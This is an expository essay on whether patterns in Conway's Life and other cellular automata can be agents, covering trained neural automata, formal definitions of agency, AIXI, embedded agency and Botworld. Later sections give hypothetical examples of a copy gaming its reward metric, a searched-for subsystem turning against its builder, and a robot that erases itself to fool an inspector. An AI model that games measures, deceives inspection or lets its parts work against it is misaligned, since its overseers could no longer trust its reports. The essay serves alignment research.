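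*BraiNCA* (2026) applies a similar method to landing a simulated spacecraft, with a separate region of the grid for each of four actions. Two of its four designs add direct links between distant cells, so they are not cellular automata in the strict sense.

### Multiplication, addition and handwritten digits

Béna and colleagues separate the rule, the state and the hardware, which other neural automata mix together. The rule is the trained network, and the state is the set of numbers that change during a run. The hardware is a fixed layer that specifies, for example, whether each cell is an input or an output and which operation to carry out. They trained one rule to move, rotate, transpose or multiply matrices, depending on the hardware.

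The researchers then used this automaton to run another neural network, a simple classifier of handwritten digits. The automaton did only the multiplications. An ordinary computer trained the classifier, split its calculation into eight-by-eight blocks, placed the image data and weights on the grid, and combined the results. The version run on the automaton identified about 60 percent of the digits correctly, compared with 84 percent for the original, because small errors built up across the blocks.

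Here the rule and hardware provide the ability to multiply, and the pattern of weights on the grid provides the ability to recognise digits, so the same rule will run a different classifier if we change the weights. Béna and colleagues also showed that they could leave the rule alone and train only new hardware for a new task, which was twice as fast as retraining everything. This is the closest that any of these trained systems comes to Flint's set-up, although training had already made the rule responsive to hardware of this kind. Nothing on the grid can damage the hardware, a convenience it shares with Janzing and Wocjan's bricks.

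Two 2026 papers use separate rules for different tasks that need exact answers. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) lays out the digits of a multiplication on a two-dimensional grid so that a rule with only 321 trainable parameters can work on them locally. In *NCPU*, Zhechev and Walas (2026) trained logic gates and adders. They represented each bit as a disc with a radius of four cells, put the inputs on the left of the grid and read the output on the right.

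Zhechev and Walas checked their adders on every possible pair of inputs. Of 13 models that add four-bit numbers, 11 made no mistakes and two made one mistake each in 256 sums. Two eight-bit models made seven and six mistakes in 65,536 sums. Nobody programmed the rule to carry a 1 from one column to the next, but the carry travels up the grid as a wave, taking about 3.5 generations per bit. Rules trained on sums of three or more bits also got at least 98 percent of output bits right on eight-bit sums.

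Zhechev and Walas trained their models on runs of up to 128 generations, but when they ran four of them for longer, three had lost most of their correct answers by generation 256. The cart-pole controller lasted far longer, partly because each training run continued from a pooled grid that had already been through many earlier runs, so the rule had to keep working on grids of any age. Buckingham and Niemiec's glider adder works indefinitely as long as nothing disturbs it.

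### Learners that overwrite cells

*Control of Cellular Automata by Moving Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Bagnoli, Sellami and colleagues, 2026) studies a small version of the control problem, in which learners move around a grid and try to bring its density of on cells to a target. Each learner counts the on cells in a three-by-three square and can overwrite the middle cell. Its strategy is a list of ten probabilities of turning that cell on, one for each count from 0 to 9. It learns by flipping the cell, waiting one generation and counting again. If the count has moved closer to the target, the learner becomes more likely to make the same choice again.

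When cells keep their state until a learner changes them, the learners turn cells on when the count is too low and off when it is too high, and the density approaches the target. Bagnoli and colleagues then changed the rule so that any cell with eight off neighbours flips by itself. Without learners, the density under this rule never settles below about 0.38. With a target of zero, 20 learners on a 100 by 100 grid only got it down to about 0.3.

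In Life, the learners' target density was between 0.01 and 0.03, a range Life reaches without help. They could not learn what to do in an empty patch, because a single cell turned on there dies at once, so the flip makes no difference. The strategy they learned turned the whole grid off. Only an impossible target, with all nine cells on, kept any cells on, and the grid's density was then 0.06.

Bagnoli and colleagues conclude that control becomes impossible when the environment has active dynamics of its own. Their experiments support this only for learners that have no memory, write one cell at a time and judge each change after one generation. Turning on three cells in an L-shape, for example, would have produced a stable block in the empty patch.

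Turning the whole grid off counted as a failure, but it would be a great success for a machine trying to clear ash. The learners can do this because they are outside the grid and are not patterns in Life. They can overwrite cells, an operation Life lacks, and no glider can damage them.

The same is true of CARL, the learning program in *The Artificial Experimentalist* (2026). CARL monitors a Lenia grid and keeps intervening to steer its patterns towards a goal, which a person can change during the run.

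### Seeds that pass on changes

In *Biomaker CA*, Randazzo and Mordvintsev (2023) built a world where small seeds have to grow into plant-like bodies in an environment poor in nutrients. The plants that survive produce seeds that can differ from their parents. Some populations are stable and others collapse. An experimenter can also choose by hand which variants to keep, or evolve the plants beforehand in either a complete environment or a small "Petri dish", which takes less computation.

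The plants' reproduction meets von Neumann's condition that offspring can inherit changes, unlike the births in Lenia. Part of the competence therefore belongs to a lineage of plants and can improve while the world is running. But Life's constructors are so large because they have to build a copy under a rule with no built-in support for copying. The plants did not face that problem, because Randazzo and Mordvintsev designed their world around growth and seeds.

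### What is missing

The table covers the four abilities from the opening question for these systems. Hypothesising means using past readings to form and revise expectations about the surroundings.

| System | Sensing | Hypothesising | Acting | Self-reproduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenia patterns of Hamon and colleagues | By contact | Not shown | Move and turn, but cannot change obstacles | Occasional, without inherited changes |
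| Pole controller of Variengien and colleagues | Protected input cells | No learning after training | Output cells drive the cart | None |
| Matrix automaton of Béna and colleagues | Builder supplies the data | None | None | None |
| Adders of Zhechev and Walas | Builder supplies the data | None | None | None |
| Learners of Bagnoli and colleagues | Count nine cells | Ten probabilities learned from experience | Overwrite one cell | None |
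| Plants of Randazzo and Mordvintsev | Local conditions | Not shown | Grow | Yes, with inherited changes |

Bagnoli and colleagues' learners come closest to forming hypotheses, but they are outside the automaton, and their ten probabilities give no information about anything beyond the next few cells. None of the patterns has been shown to keep a record of its surroundings and use it later. Hamon and colleagues suggest adding environments in which a pattern needs memory to anticipate danger, and Variengien and colleagues suggest storing past events in the cells.

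Patterns that learn may be difficult to produce by training. Hamon and colleagues stopped at 50 generations because the gradient tends to fade as it passes back through more of them. A record that becomes useful only after 10,000 generations would not affect the score of such a short run, so the search would not select for keeping it. Training on a pool of old grids can make a rule stable, but it does not by itself reward a pattern for remembering what it met. A search for patterns that learn would have to score them on tasks where an early encounter changes what they should do much later.

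## Judging whether the pattern is an agent

A search that rewarded memory might one day produce a pattern that learns. Whether that pattern would be an agent depends on the test, and the tests that people have proposed disagree. Five cases show where:

- *The glider* and *the eater* need no introduction.
- *The sealed planner* is a computer like Rendell's. It runs a planning program in otherwise empty space and has no contact with the cells around it.
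- *The fixed replicator* clears ash, copies itself and draws a picture, using methods that its designer settled before generation 0.
- *The learner* does the same job, but it records what its probes meet, revises its expectations and chooses its methods accordingly.

Nobody has built the fixed replicator or the learner, so the verdicts on them assume that they would work.

### Influence over a larger region

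Flint suggested defining an AI by its influence, as a pattern that starts small but whose starting state strongly affects the eventual shape of a far larger region. Influence alone would make the definition too broad. Flipping one cell in a random grid that is still active can change the ash over a wide area, and a supernova affects a region much larger than the original star. Flint therefore also requires that the pattern be able to arrange the region into any simple shape.

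He gives no formula, but the control question supplies one. Let m be the contents of the corner, e the random surroundings, F^T(m, e) the grid after T generations, and N(S) the set of grids close enough to a picture S. Then m controls the grid for S if

Pr_e[ F^T(m, e) ∈ N(S) ] ≥ 0.99

and the requirement about shapes means that some version of m must do this for each simple S.

Gliders and eaters clearly fail. The sealed planner fails too, however clever its program, because it changes nothing outside itself. The fixed replicator and the learner both pass, so the test doesn't distinguish them. (Strictly, the colony passes, since one replicator does little beyond its own plot except through its descendants.) Flint's definition has the advantage of applying to any pattern, with or without input and output channels. But without running the grid to the end, it may be hard to predict whether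 a pattern will pass.

### A small target from many starting points

In another essay, Flint defined an optimising system as one that moves towards a small set of target states from a wide range of starting states, despite disturbances. Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar turned this into exact definitions for Life in *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life*. They needed a way to put one pattern into different surroundings, because a single run of a deterministic grid doesn't show what the pattern would have done elsewhere. If p is the pattern, c is a grid that supplies the surroundings, and m marks the cells that p takes over, the combined grid is

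c(p)(i, j) = p(i, j) where m(i, j) is true, and c(i, j) elsewhere

By default, m covers p's on cells and every cell that touches one. The other definitions build on this:

- A *property* P is a set of grids, such as all grids that show a certain picture.
- p is *robust* for P within a set of surroundings C if, for every c in C, the run that starts from c(p) reaches a grid in P at some generation.
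- The *basin of attraction* of p and P is the largest C for which this holds.
- p is *retargetable* for a set of properties if there is one C such that, for each P in the set, a small change to p produces a pattern that is robust for P within C.

A pattern looks more like an optimiser as C gets larger and P gets smaller. In these terms, the control question asks whether any corner pattern has a basin that covers 99 percent of random surroundings when P is the set of grids close to a smiley face. (The only difference is that Flint fixes the generation.)

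Krakovna and Kumar count the eater as an optimising system because it returns to the same state after absorbing a glider. They don't count the block or the glider. A glider never returns to its old course after something deflects it. But these are differences of degree. Cunningham pointed out in a comment that a block recovers from losing any one of its four cells, though not from gaining a live cell next to it, and that nothing behind a glider can catch up with it. He also said it was an open problem whether any pattern in Life recovers from every possible flip of a single cell. Krakovna and Kumar leave open how to measure the sizes of C and P, so their definitions rank some patterns but don't set a threshold.

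The sealed planner is retargetable, because a new input on its tape gives it a new result to produce. It is robust only in the weak sense that distant still lifes don't disturb it. Krakovna and Kumar suspect that retargetability and robustness conflict, since anything that lets a builder easily change the machine's target may also let its surroundings change it. The fixed replicator and the learner would both need to protect the picture stored on their tapes. The learner has the harder task, because its surroundings must be able to change its beliefs but not its goal.

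### What a pattern can survive

A glider does better on a test from biology. Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela described living things as networks of processes that keep producing the same network. They defined a system's *cognitive domain* as all the interactions it can take part in without losing its identity. Randall Beer worked out a glider's full cognitive domain in *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* (2014).

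Beer's glider includes the off cells that touch its five on cells, because it can't advance unless they are off. It has two basic shapes, each in four orientations and two mirror images, which makes 16 states. The 24 cells around it have 2^24, or 16,777,216, possible settings, and Beer tried them all on both shapes. The result is a map

F(g, k) = g′

where g is the glider's state, k is a class of settings that all have the same effect, and g′ is either its next state or ∅, which means there is no glider any more. One shape survives 72,440 of the settings for one generation and the other survives 22,496, so more than 99.5 percent are fatal to either. The survivable settings fall into six classes. In two of them, the glider carries on as if it were alone. One class changes its next shape but not its direction, two reverse its direction, and one reflects its path. The glider can't distinguish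 settings within a class, because they all leave it in the same state.

Most of these survivals are brief. Only 2,241 of the 72,440 settings leave a glider after more than ten generations, even with empty space all around. *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles* (Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul, 2024) also allows the next ring of cells to vary. Its counts imply that the glider then survives even one generation in only about one in 790 settings. The glider's odds are better in ash, because most of the cells there are off.

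Ezequiel Di Paolo objected that such a system can only survive or be destroyed, with no better or worse in between. In his view, a real agent also regulates itself in relation to the limits of what it can survive. Beer replied that a glider's reactions do affect its prospects, since each state leaves it vulnerable to different things. This means some states are safer than others, but it doesn't show that the glider does anything to reach them. In empty space, it alternates between the tougher shape and the weaker one regardless of what it is about to encounter.

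Beer says that the devices enthusiasts use to turn gliders destroy the original glider and create another a few generations later. By the same standard, an eater loses its identity whenever it absorbs a glider, because for a few generations its cells don't form an eater. We could count the intermediate shapes as states of the eater, but then whether it keeps its identity depends on which shapes we choose to count.

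The sealed planner has a very small cognitive domain, because nearly any contact destroys it. The fixed replicator and the learner have large ones, and the learner's later reactions also depend on its experience. A glider's reactions depend on its experience too, but only very slightly, because it has just 16 states apart from its position and so can carry at most four bits of information about its past in them.

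### Patterns that act and perceive

All these tests assume we already know which cells make up the candidate. *Towards information based spatiotemporal patterns as a foundation for agent representation* (Biehl, Ikegami and Polani, 2016) sets three requirements for any definition of an agent. The definition must allow for *metabolism*, because organisms replace their material; *motility*, because a moving agent leaves the cells it occupied; and *counterfactual variation*, because a different starting grid may put the agent somewhere else or contain no agent at all. A candidate need not show these features itself, so an eater is not ruled out for standing still. But a definition that ties an agent to a fixed set of cells no longer picks out a glider after a few generations.

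Biehl and colleagues therefore start from lists of cell states at particular places and generations. Most such lists are arbitrary. To find the ones that belong together, they divide a list x_O into parts x_b and compare its probability with the product of the probabilities of the parts:

mi(x_O) = log2( p(x_O) / Π_b p(x_b) )

The pattern is integrated if this is positive for every possible division.

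A calculation that isn't from their paper shows how strict this is. A coin flip sets each cell in generation 0, and the pattern is a block with its border of 12 off cells in generation 0, plus the block's four on cells in generation 1. The pattern's 16 cells in generation 0 have a probability of 2^−16 and guarantee its four cells in generation 1. A given two-by-two square is entirely on in generation 1 for 1,005 of the 65,536 settings of the cells that determine it, so dividing the pattern between the two generations gives log2(65,536/1,005), or 6.0 bits. But separating one of the on cells in generation 0 from the rest of the pattern gives zero, because a block missing one cell grows it back, so the rest is equally likely whether that cell is on or off. This pattern therefore isn't integrated, even though a block seems as much like a single object as almost anything in Life.

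Biehl and Polani (2017), in *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns*, take the list of entities as given and define what it means for one of them to act. An entity acts at generation t if there is another possible history in which

1. an entity occupies the same cells at generation t,
2. every other cell on the grid is the same at generation t, and
3. the two entities differ at generation t + 1.

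Nothing in the surroundings could then predict which of the two things was about to happen. If the agent has a fixed boundary, with a state M inside and an environment E outside, it can act exactly when

H(M_(t+1) | E_t) > 0

which means that knowing the whole environment still leaves some uncertainty about the agent's next state. Perception works the other way round. Two environments e and e′ count as the same perception for an agent in state m_t if they give every possible next state the same probability:

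p(m_(t+1) | m_t, e) = p(m_(t+1) | m_t, e′)

In a deterministic world like Life, this sorts surroundings in much the same way as Beer's classes.

Gliders can act by this definition, as these two show:

```
 O O O        O . O
 . . O        . O O
 . O .        . O .
```

Together with the off cells that touch them, both gliders occupy the same 22 cells, so they can have identical surroundings. But the left glider is heading up and to the right, while the other is heading down and to the right. The surroundings therefore don't determine which way the glider goes, which is all the definition requires for an action. Biehl and Polani say that actions need not have a purpose and that they don't yet have a definition of goal-directedness. Even random events could count as actions unless some other condition excludes them.

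The sealed planner acts, because its memory could have been different in the same surroundings, but it perceives nothing outside itself. The eater perceives, because an arriving glider changes its next state, but it acts only if the list of entities includes something else that could have occupied the same cells. The fixed replicator and the learner both perceive and act.

In the preprint *Proto-Cognitive Bases of Agency*, Rodriguez Vergara and Husbands (2025) set a higher standard, which they call self-determination: a system must influence its next state more than its environment does. Going by Beer's counts, a glider seems to meet this standard only when it has enough space around it. It carries on undisturbed in 11 percent of the 72,440 settings it can survive, and in the rest its surroundings change its course. Rodriguez Vergara and Husbands regard self-determination as necessary for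 agency but not sufficient.

### Predicting by beliefs and goals

The philosopher Daniel Dennett explained agency in terms of prediction. To take the *intentional stance* towards something, we treat it as rational, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will do whatever best serves those wants given those beliefs. For Dennett, anything whose behaviour we can reliably predict this way is a believer in the full sense, though he offered no formula for testing this. He contrasted the intentional stance with the physical stance, in which we predict from the laws of physics, and the design stance, in which we assume that each part does what its designer intended.

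In Life the physical stance always works, because anyone can apply the rule cell by cell, but it may take an enormous amount of work. One step of Rendell's first Turing machine takes about 30 billion cell updates, while someone who knows the design can read the result from a small table. The intentional stance has to save a lot more work beyond that. It saves none for a glider or an eater. For example, "it moves one cell diagonally every four generations" fully predicts what a glider does, and adding that the glider wants to travel doesn't improve the prediction.

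The sealed planner passes easily. If it is playing chess against itself, we can often predict its next move by looking for a good one, without knowing anything about its circuits. But its beliefs are about chess, not the grid. The intentional stance helps us little in predicting the fixed replicator. We can predict what it does when it succeeds by assuming it wants to clear the ash, but from its design we can also predict what it does when it gets stuck, such as repeating a failed test forever. The learner would give up on that test and try another, so it makes sense to ask what it has found out so far.

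One objection is that this makes agency depend on the observer, because a being that could compute the whole grid instantly would never need to mention beliefs. Dennett answered that such a being would miss a pattern that is really there. He did not see determinism as an obstacle either. According to Scientific American's *Quantum Mechanics, Free Will and the Game of Life*, he took Life to show that deterministic rules can produce structures capable of "action" and "control".

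| Case | Influence (Flint) | Optimisation (Krakovna and Kumar) | Cognitive domain (Beer) | Action and perception (Biehl and Polani) | Intentional stance (Dennett) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glider | No | No | Small, six classes | Both | No use |
| Eater | No | Yes, for gliders on the right path | Depends on which shapes count as an eater | Perceives; action depends on the list of entities | No use |
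| Sealed planner | No | Retargetable but barely robust | Very small | Acts only | Useful, but its beliefs aren't about the grid |
| Fixed replicator | Yes | Yes | Large | Both | Little use |
| Learner | Yes | Yes | Large, and changes with experience | Both | Useful |

Only the learner does well in every column. The fixed replicator does as well except in the columns where memory matters, so the dispute over Flint's AI hypothesis is largely about the difference between these two machines.

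### The case for the AI hypothesis

The hypothesis is that any pattern which comes to control a region much larger than itself does so by perception, cognition and action that are recognisably like an AI's. If this is true, the fixed replicator either can't work or contains more intelligence than its description suggests. Flint doesn't divide his reasoning into premises, but it seems to need three:

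1. The pattern can't know its surroundings in advance, so it has to sense them and act on what it finds.
2. The surroundings are too varied for a fixed set of responses, so it has to work out what to do.
3. Anything that senses, works out what to do and acts in this way is recognisably like an AI.

His evidence is mainly a comparison. Chairs, logic gates and glider guns don't reshape the world around them, whereas humans do, and AIs might.

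### Does control require sensing?

The mathematician Lionel Levine proposed the "infectious Turing machine" in a comment. On a tape, the first premise is false, because a head that can overwrite any symbol doesn't need information about what was there. But this is mostly due to the rule of such a world, which provides a head that no symbol can damage.

Levine's example doesn't settle whether sensing is necessary in Life, which has neither overwriting nor an indestructible head. Callahan's triplets of gliders, which clear scattered blocks without locating them, are better evidence that sensing isn't always necessary, though they deal with only one kind of object. Krakovna and Kumar list as an open question whether any theorems show that a pattern needs something like perception to be robust in certain surroundings, and nobody has proved one that covers ash.

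### Does control require thought?

itaibn's objection to the second premise distinguishes two kinds of intelligence. *Inner* intelligence belongs to the object itself and shows in how it responds to new situations. *Outer* intelligence is what it takes to create the object, and it shows in the ingenuity of the design. A hard-coded method for clearing ash may take a lot of outer intelligence to find but very little inner intelligence to apply, because ash is statistically the same everywhere.

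Flint replied that our universe is just as uniform, yet seems to need something like an AI to reshape it. itaibn answered that our universe is uniform only at the largest scales. At smaller scales it contains stars, planets and raindrops, and intelligence is valuable because it can deal with such variety. Random grids in Life seem to have nothing between small debris and large-scale sameness. itaibn also expected that controlling our universe would take less inner intelligence than humans have, if life is rare.

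Rival machines would add variety, and itaibn accepted that a controller might then have to be intelligent, but it would need to be only slightly better than its rivals. A chess player rated 300 points above an opponent can expect to score about 85 percent, though 300 points is a small gap on the scale from no strategy to perfect play. The controller might not need even that advantage, because its designer could have used brute force to find a group of gliders that breaks through a particular defence. Flint asked on what basis anyone could call the regular loser the more intelligent of the two. itaibn answered that the winner might be better at fighting and worse at most other things.

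Hobson also argued that if the surroundings are chaotic, they will have changed completely by the time a machine has finished thinking about them. The machine can then reason usefully only about Life in general, which its designer could have done beforehand. This argument applies while the grid is active, but most ash stays put until something hits it, so even a slow machine has time to think about it.

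### What counts as an AI?

The AI researcher Richard Ngo pointed out that trees and bacteria also started small and have radically reshaped the Earth, and asked whether they did it through perception, cognition and action as an AI would. Flint saw no fundamental difference between trees, bacteria, humans and future AIs, but he did see one between that group and a second group containing rocks, armchairs, the Mars rover Opportunity and current self-driving cars. Ngo replied that only some of the first group are intelligent, and that Flint was using "AI" in a very unusual sense. Flint answered that if he built a robot that gathered resources and reproduced as well as a bacterium, any robotics conference would accept it as an AI.

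This defence weakens the hypothesis. If a mechanical bacterium is enough like an AI, the fixed replicator is too, and the third premise holds only because "AI" covers almost anything that spreads. Flint said that he had nearly called his claim "the life hypothesis", and conceded that this version might be too vague or circular. He still thought it contained a substantial claim, that open-ended, intelligent autonomy can be described in terms of low-level physics.

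Another commenter gave Ngo a better answer, saying that Flint's controller must be able to produce any of a wide range of states. Bacteria filled the air with oxygen, but no small change to the first bacterium would have made its descendants draw a face instead. In Krakovna and Kumar's terms, bacteria have had enormous influence but are hardly retargetable. This requirement excludes bacteria and trees, but not the fixed replicator, which would draw a different picture if its designer put that picture on the tape.

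Hobson also objected that a very intelligent system might not want to affect the future much. This doesn't contradict the hypothesis, because Flint claims that everything with such control is an AI, not that every AI has such control. But it does count against defining AI by influence. Such a definition would also exclude the sealed planner, however intelligent its program was.

### What would settle it

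The hypothesis can't be true of every possible physics, because Levine's tape is a counterexample, but it remains open for Life. A fixed replicator that cleared ash and drew pictures to order would refute it, unless we stretch "AI-like" to include the replicator. Flint said that he would then want to study such machines instead of intelligent ones, because he cares about intelligence for its power to direct the future. He would also want to know why our universe was different, if it was.

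The second premise is more plausible where the surroundings vary in ways the designer can't foresee, as they would under Kosoy's amendment. Even there, a machine's success is evidence only that either the machine or whatever produced it is intelligent, and itaibn counts natural selection as a possible designer. To find out which, we would have to put the machine somewhere its designer never planned for, such as a field of regularly spaced eaters. The fixed replicator would keep using methods meant for ash, while the learner would have a chance of finding a new one. Coin flips can't test this, because they produce the same kind of surroundings every time.

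## What the machine shows about models of embedded agents

To build the learner, a designer would need an exact account of how an agent should learn and choose. The best-known account is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter published in 2000. AIXI is a mathematical definition, not a runnable program. It is also the clearest example of a dualistic model, in which the agent and its environment are separate and interact only through fixed input and output channels.

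### An agent outside its world

At each step AIXI sends out an action a and receives an observation o and a reward r. If the last step is m, its rule for step k, as *Embedded Agency* gives it, is

a_k = argmax_(a_k) Σ_(o_k r_k) … max_(a_m) Σ_(o_m r_m) [r_k + … + r_m] Σ_(q : U(q, a_1…a_m) = o_1r_1…o_mr_m) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The rule is easiest to read from the right. U is a universal Turing machine, and q is any program that prints these observations and rewards when given these actions. A program of ℓ(q) bits has weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), much as in Solomonoff's prior. AIXI multiplies the weights by the rewards still to come and sums the results over everything it might observe. It chooses the best action at every step, working backwards from m to k.

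Suppose one step remains and only two programs fit the past. A 10-bit program gives a reward of 1 for action A and nothing for B, while a 12-bit program gives 5 for B and nothing for A. Action A is worth 1 × 2^−10 and B 5 × 2^−12, a ratio of 4 to 5. AIXI chooses B, even though the program that rewards A is four times as probable.

Several of the rule's assumptions fail for a pattern on a grid. The first is that the agent affects the world only through its actions. In the formula, an action is a symbol that U reads. In Life, an action such as firing a glider down a certain lane consists of certain cells being on at a certain time, and the machine's other cells can affect the world too. If a stray glider hits the memory, the collision may send out debris that depends on what the memory contained, even though the machine didn't choose that as an action.

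AIXI also needs unlimited computation. The 10^40 cells in Flint's corner each update 10^60 times in the time allowed, for a total of 10^100 updates. Even if one cell update were enough to run a program for one step, the machine could run only the programs of up to about 330 bits, for one step each. AIXI considers programs of every length and, like Solomonoff's inductor, requires the eventual output of each.

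Finally, AIXI assumes that nothing in the world can damage or rewrite its policy, its way of choosing actions. Some programs q can imitate damage, for example by ignoring every action after a glider arrives. But nothing in the rule connects that glider with AIXI's calculation, so AIXI has no special reason to expect the damage before it happens. When it plans ahead, it assumes that it will make every later choice by the same rule.

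*Embedded Agency*, by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, contrasts embedded agents with AIXI and divides what AIXI lacks into four problems: decision theory, embedded world-models, robust delegation and subsystem alignment. A machine in Life would face all four.

### Choosing when the grid is already fixed

Suppose the machine can fire a glider down lane A to clear five objects or down lane B to clear ten. It stores the decision as a boat, as the OTCA metapixel does. If there is a boat, the glider turns into lane A; otherwise it flies straight into lane B. The starting grid determines that there will be a boat. What would have happened if the machine had chosen B?

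Switching off just the boat's corner cell leaves a tub, a four-cell still life that the circuit was never designed to handle, so the change damages the machine rather than giving it another decision. If we remove all five cells of the boat, the glider does fly into lane B. But the rest of the memory still contains a calculation that ended in A, and a machine that checks its own records might conclude that something had hit it. The altered grid may also be a Garden of Eden, a configuration with no possible predecessor.

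Another approach is to change the starting grid so that the machine actually reaches the other decision, B. This gives a consistent history, but many different corners lead to B, and they needn't lead to the same future. Krakovna and Kumar use a similar method in their definitions, where they put different patterns into the same surroundings. This method works for someone who studies the grid from outside and has already decided which cells to replace. Demski and Garrabrant point out that separating the agent from everything else in this way is most of the difficulty, and an agent inside the grid can't start with that separation already made.

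If the machine knows that it will choose A, it can't use ordinary probability theory to evaluate B. The probability of clearing ten objects given B is the probability of both divided by the probability of B. This is 0/0, so it is undefined.

A machine that reasons by proof can get a wrong answer, which is worse than getting none. *Embedded Agency* shows this with the five-and-ten problem, a choice between a five-dollar and a ten-dollar bill. The two lanes can stand in for the bills. The machine spends a long time searching for a proof of a sentence of the form "If I choose A, I clear x objects, and if I choose B, I clear y." It chooses A if it finds a proof where x is greater than y, and otherwise it chooses B. Let P be the sentence "If I choose A, I clear five, and if I choose B, I clear none."

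1. Suppose a proof of P exists. The machine finds it and chooses A.
2. It then clears five objects, so the first half of P is true. The second half is also true, because logic counts any if-then sentence with a false condition as true.
3. So a proof of P would make P true, and the machine's logic can prove this.
4. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, a system that can prove that a proof of P would make P true can also prove P.

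The proof therefore exists, and given enough time the machine finds it and clears five objects instead of ten. In a simple world, a machine could avoid this by looking for the shortest proofs first. But proofs that work out what will actually happen get longer as the world gets harder to predict, while the misleading ones don't get much longer. In Life, working out what will happen may require following billions of cell updates, so the machine could still find a misleading proof first.

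Adding some uncertainty doesn't necessarily help. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that nearly always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It expects disaster on the right because it would be insane by then, so it keeps going left. In Life, a stray glider could cause the same kind of damage. If the machine would fire down lane B only after a glider hit its decision circuit, then firing down B is correlated with being damaged, regardless of what it would achieve for an undamaged machine.

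The machine could sometimes try an action that it can't predict. It would then learn what B does, if it survived the experiment. But an action done unpredictably can have different consequences from the same action done out of habit, especially if others can read the machine's program.

Kennaway's rotated duplicate gives an exact example of this problem. The grid stays symmetrical, so the machines in the two corners always make the same choices. Removing the boat from one machine breaks the symmetry and gives a future in which only that machine fires down lane B. Changing the program in both corners gives a future in which both do. If the two gliders would collide, a machine deciding which lane to use needs to consider the future in which both fire, which removing one boat doesn't show.

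### Models, successors and parts

The problem of embedded world-models is that the machine can't contain the grid it has to reason about. If it starts by giving a theory of the ash a probability of 1 in 1,000, Bayes' theorem still guarantees that its predictions will never be worse than that theory's by more than log2(1,000), or about 10 bits in total, however long it runs. This holds even if all its theories are false. But *Embedded Agency* warns that the guarantee covers only predictions. When the truth isn't among the theories, the machine's confidence can swing between them forever, and its estimates of hidden quantities can be badly wrong.

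The machine also has to choose what its theories describe. A theory of blocks and gliders is much smaller than a theory of cells, but it fails during a collision, when there may be no definite number of gliders. A machine whose goal was to preserve gliders would then have to decide what that goal meant in terms of cells.

Robust delegation concerns the machine's successors, including later versions of itself. If the machine builds a more capable successor, it can't predict everything the successor will do, or it would already be as capable. So it has to trust the successor's reasoning without knowing its conclusions. Agents that trust their successors for no good reason can put off a task for ever. In Life, each new body might leave a troublesome eater for the next body to remove, on the grounds that the next one would surely do it. (A deadline such as Flint's should prevent this, because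 the last body can't pass the job on.)

The machine also needs to judge how well its copies are doing. Suppose it rewards a copy for clearing a lane and takes a run of silent pings as proof. A copy could get a perfect score by building an eater at the entrance to the lane, because the eater would absorb every ping. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to stop tracking what we care about once someone optimises for it. Demski and Garrabrant credit Daniel Dewey with a remedy, which is to judge the predicted results of each plan by the present standard instead of aiming for high readings later. A plan to install the eater would then score badly, provided the machine's model included the debris behind the eater.

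Subsystem alignment means keeping the parts of an agent from working against one another. Suppose the machine searches for a better ash cleaner by building thousands of candidates and keeping those that clear a test plot. The winner might be a replicator that clears the plot because it needs the space, and later needs the machine's space too. A colony can have the same trouble without any deliberate search. If the part that draws the picture is the passenger D on von Neumann's tape, a mutant without D has a shorter tape to copy, so it could reproduce faster and crowd out the machines that still draw the picture.

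### Botworld

Setting up any of these problems in Life would take an enormous pattern. In *Botworld*, another cellular automaton, they are small enough to write by hand. Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein designed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which released it in 2014 as a toy environment for studying self-modifying agents.

*Illiterate Botworld* (Soares, 2014) gives the whole rule as a computer program. Each cell is either a wall or a square, and a square can contain any number of robots and items. A robot has a frame with a certain strength, an inventory, a processor and a list of memory registers. The first register contains the robot's program, the second receives input, and the third holds the robot's next command. After the commands take effect, each robot runs its program for as many instructions as its processor allows.

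A robot can move to a neighbouring square, lift or drop an item, inspect, destroy or build a robot, or pass. Inspecting a robot reveals its processor and the full contents of its registers. The target can avoid inspection by moving away or by carrying enough shields. Rewriting another robot takes two commands. The attacker first destroys the target, which falls apart into a frame, a processor and empty registers, and in the next step builds a new robot from those parts, with any contents in the registers. A robot can rewrite its own registers just by running instructions.

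A player's score is the total value of everything that robots in the player's home square are carrying at the end. The following game uses only Soares and Fallenstein's rules, though it isn't one of theirs. The player's robot has no shields and shares the home square with a guard that has three shields and cargo worth 10 points. The only way out is an open square to the east.

| Step | Commands | Afterwards |
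|---|---|---|
| 1 | Guard passes | Both programs run |
| 2 | Guard inspects the player's robot | Guard's program checks the copied registers |
| 3 | Guard passes if they were all empty; otherwise it moves east with the cargo | The game ends |

The player's robot can't take the cargo by force, because the guard has a shield for every step. It can't escape the inspection either, because the guard leaves unless it has seen empty registers. Now compare two programs:

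| Program | What others see it do | Registers at the inspection | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A planner that passes every time and keeps its program for the next step | Pass three times | Not empty | 0 |
| One instruction that clears the input register | Pass three times | Empty | 10 |

The second program needs just one instruction because Botworld deletes each instruction from the program register as it runs. A program that doesn't write itself back is soon gone, and a robot without a command appears to pass. (A program that crashes in the first step also scores 10, because Botworld then empties all the robot's registers.)

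Both robots appear to do the same thing, yet one scores 10 and the other scores nothing. AIXI's rule requires the score to be a function of the actions, and here it isn't. A planner that considered only sequences of commands would never find the winning move, which is to erase itself, even if it examined every sequence, but one that included its own registers in its model of the world could find it.

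The game is rigged against planners. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, observe that once the environment contains an agent's code, some environment will reward every agent except that one. Losing such a game doesn't make an agent unintelligent, but the planner's loss matters because AIXI's rule can't express why it happened.

Soares and Fallenstein use Botworld to put existing theories of agents into awkward situations, such as having another robot read an agent's source code, and look for the smallest example that causes trouble, according to *Exploring Botworld*. The forum post *Creating a Proper Space to Design and Test Embedded Agents* calls Life too verbose for writing such dilemmas by hand, and Botworld useful but pretty complex.

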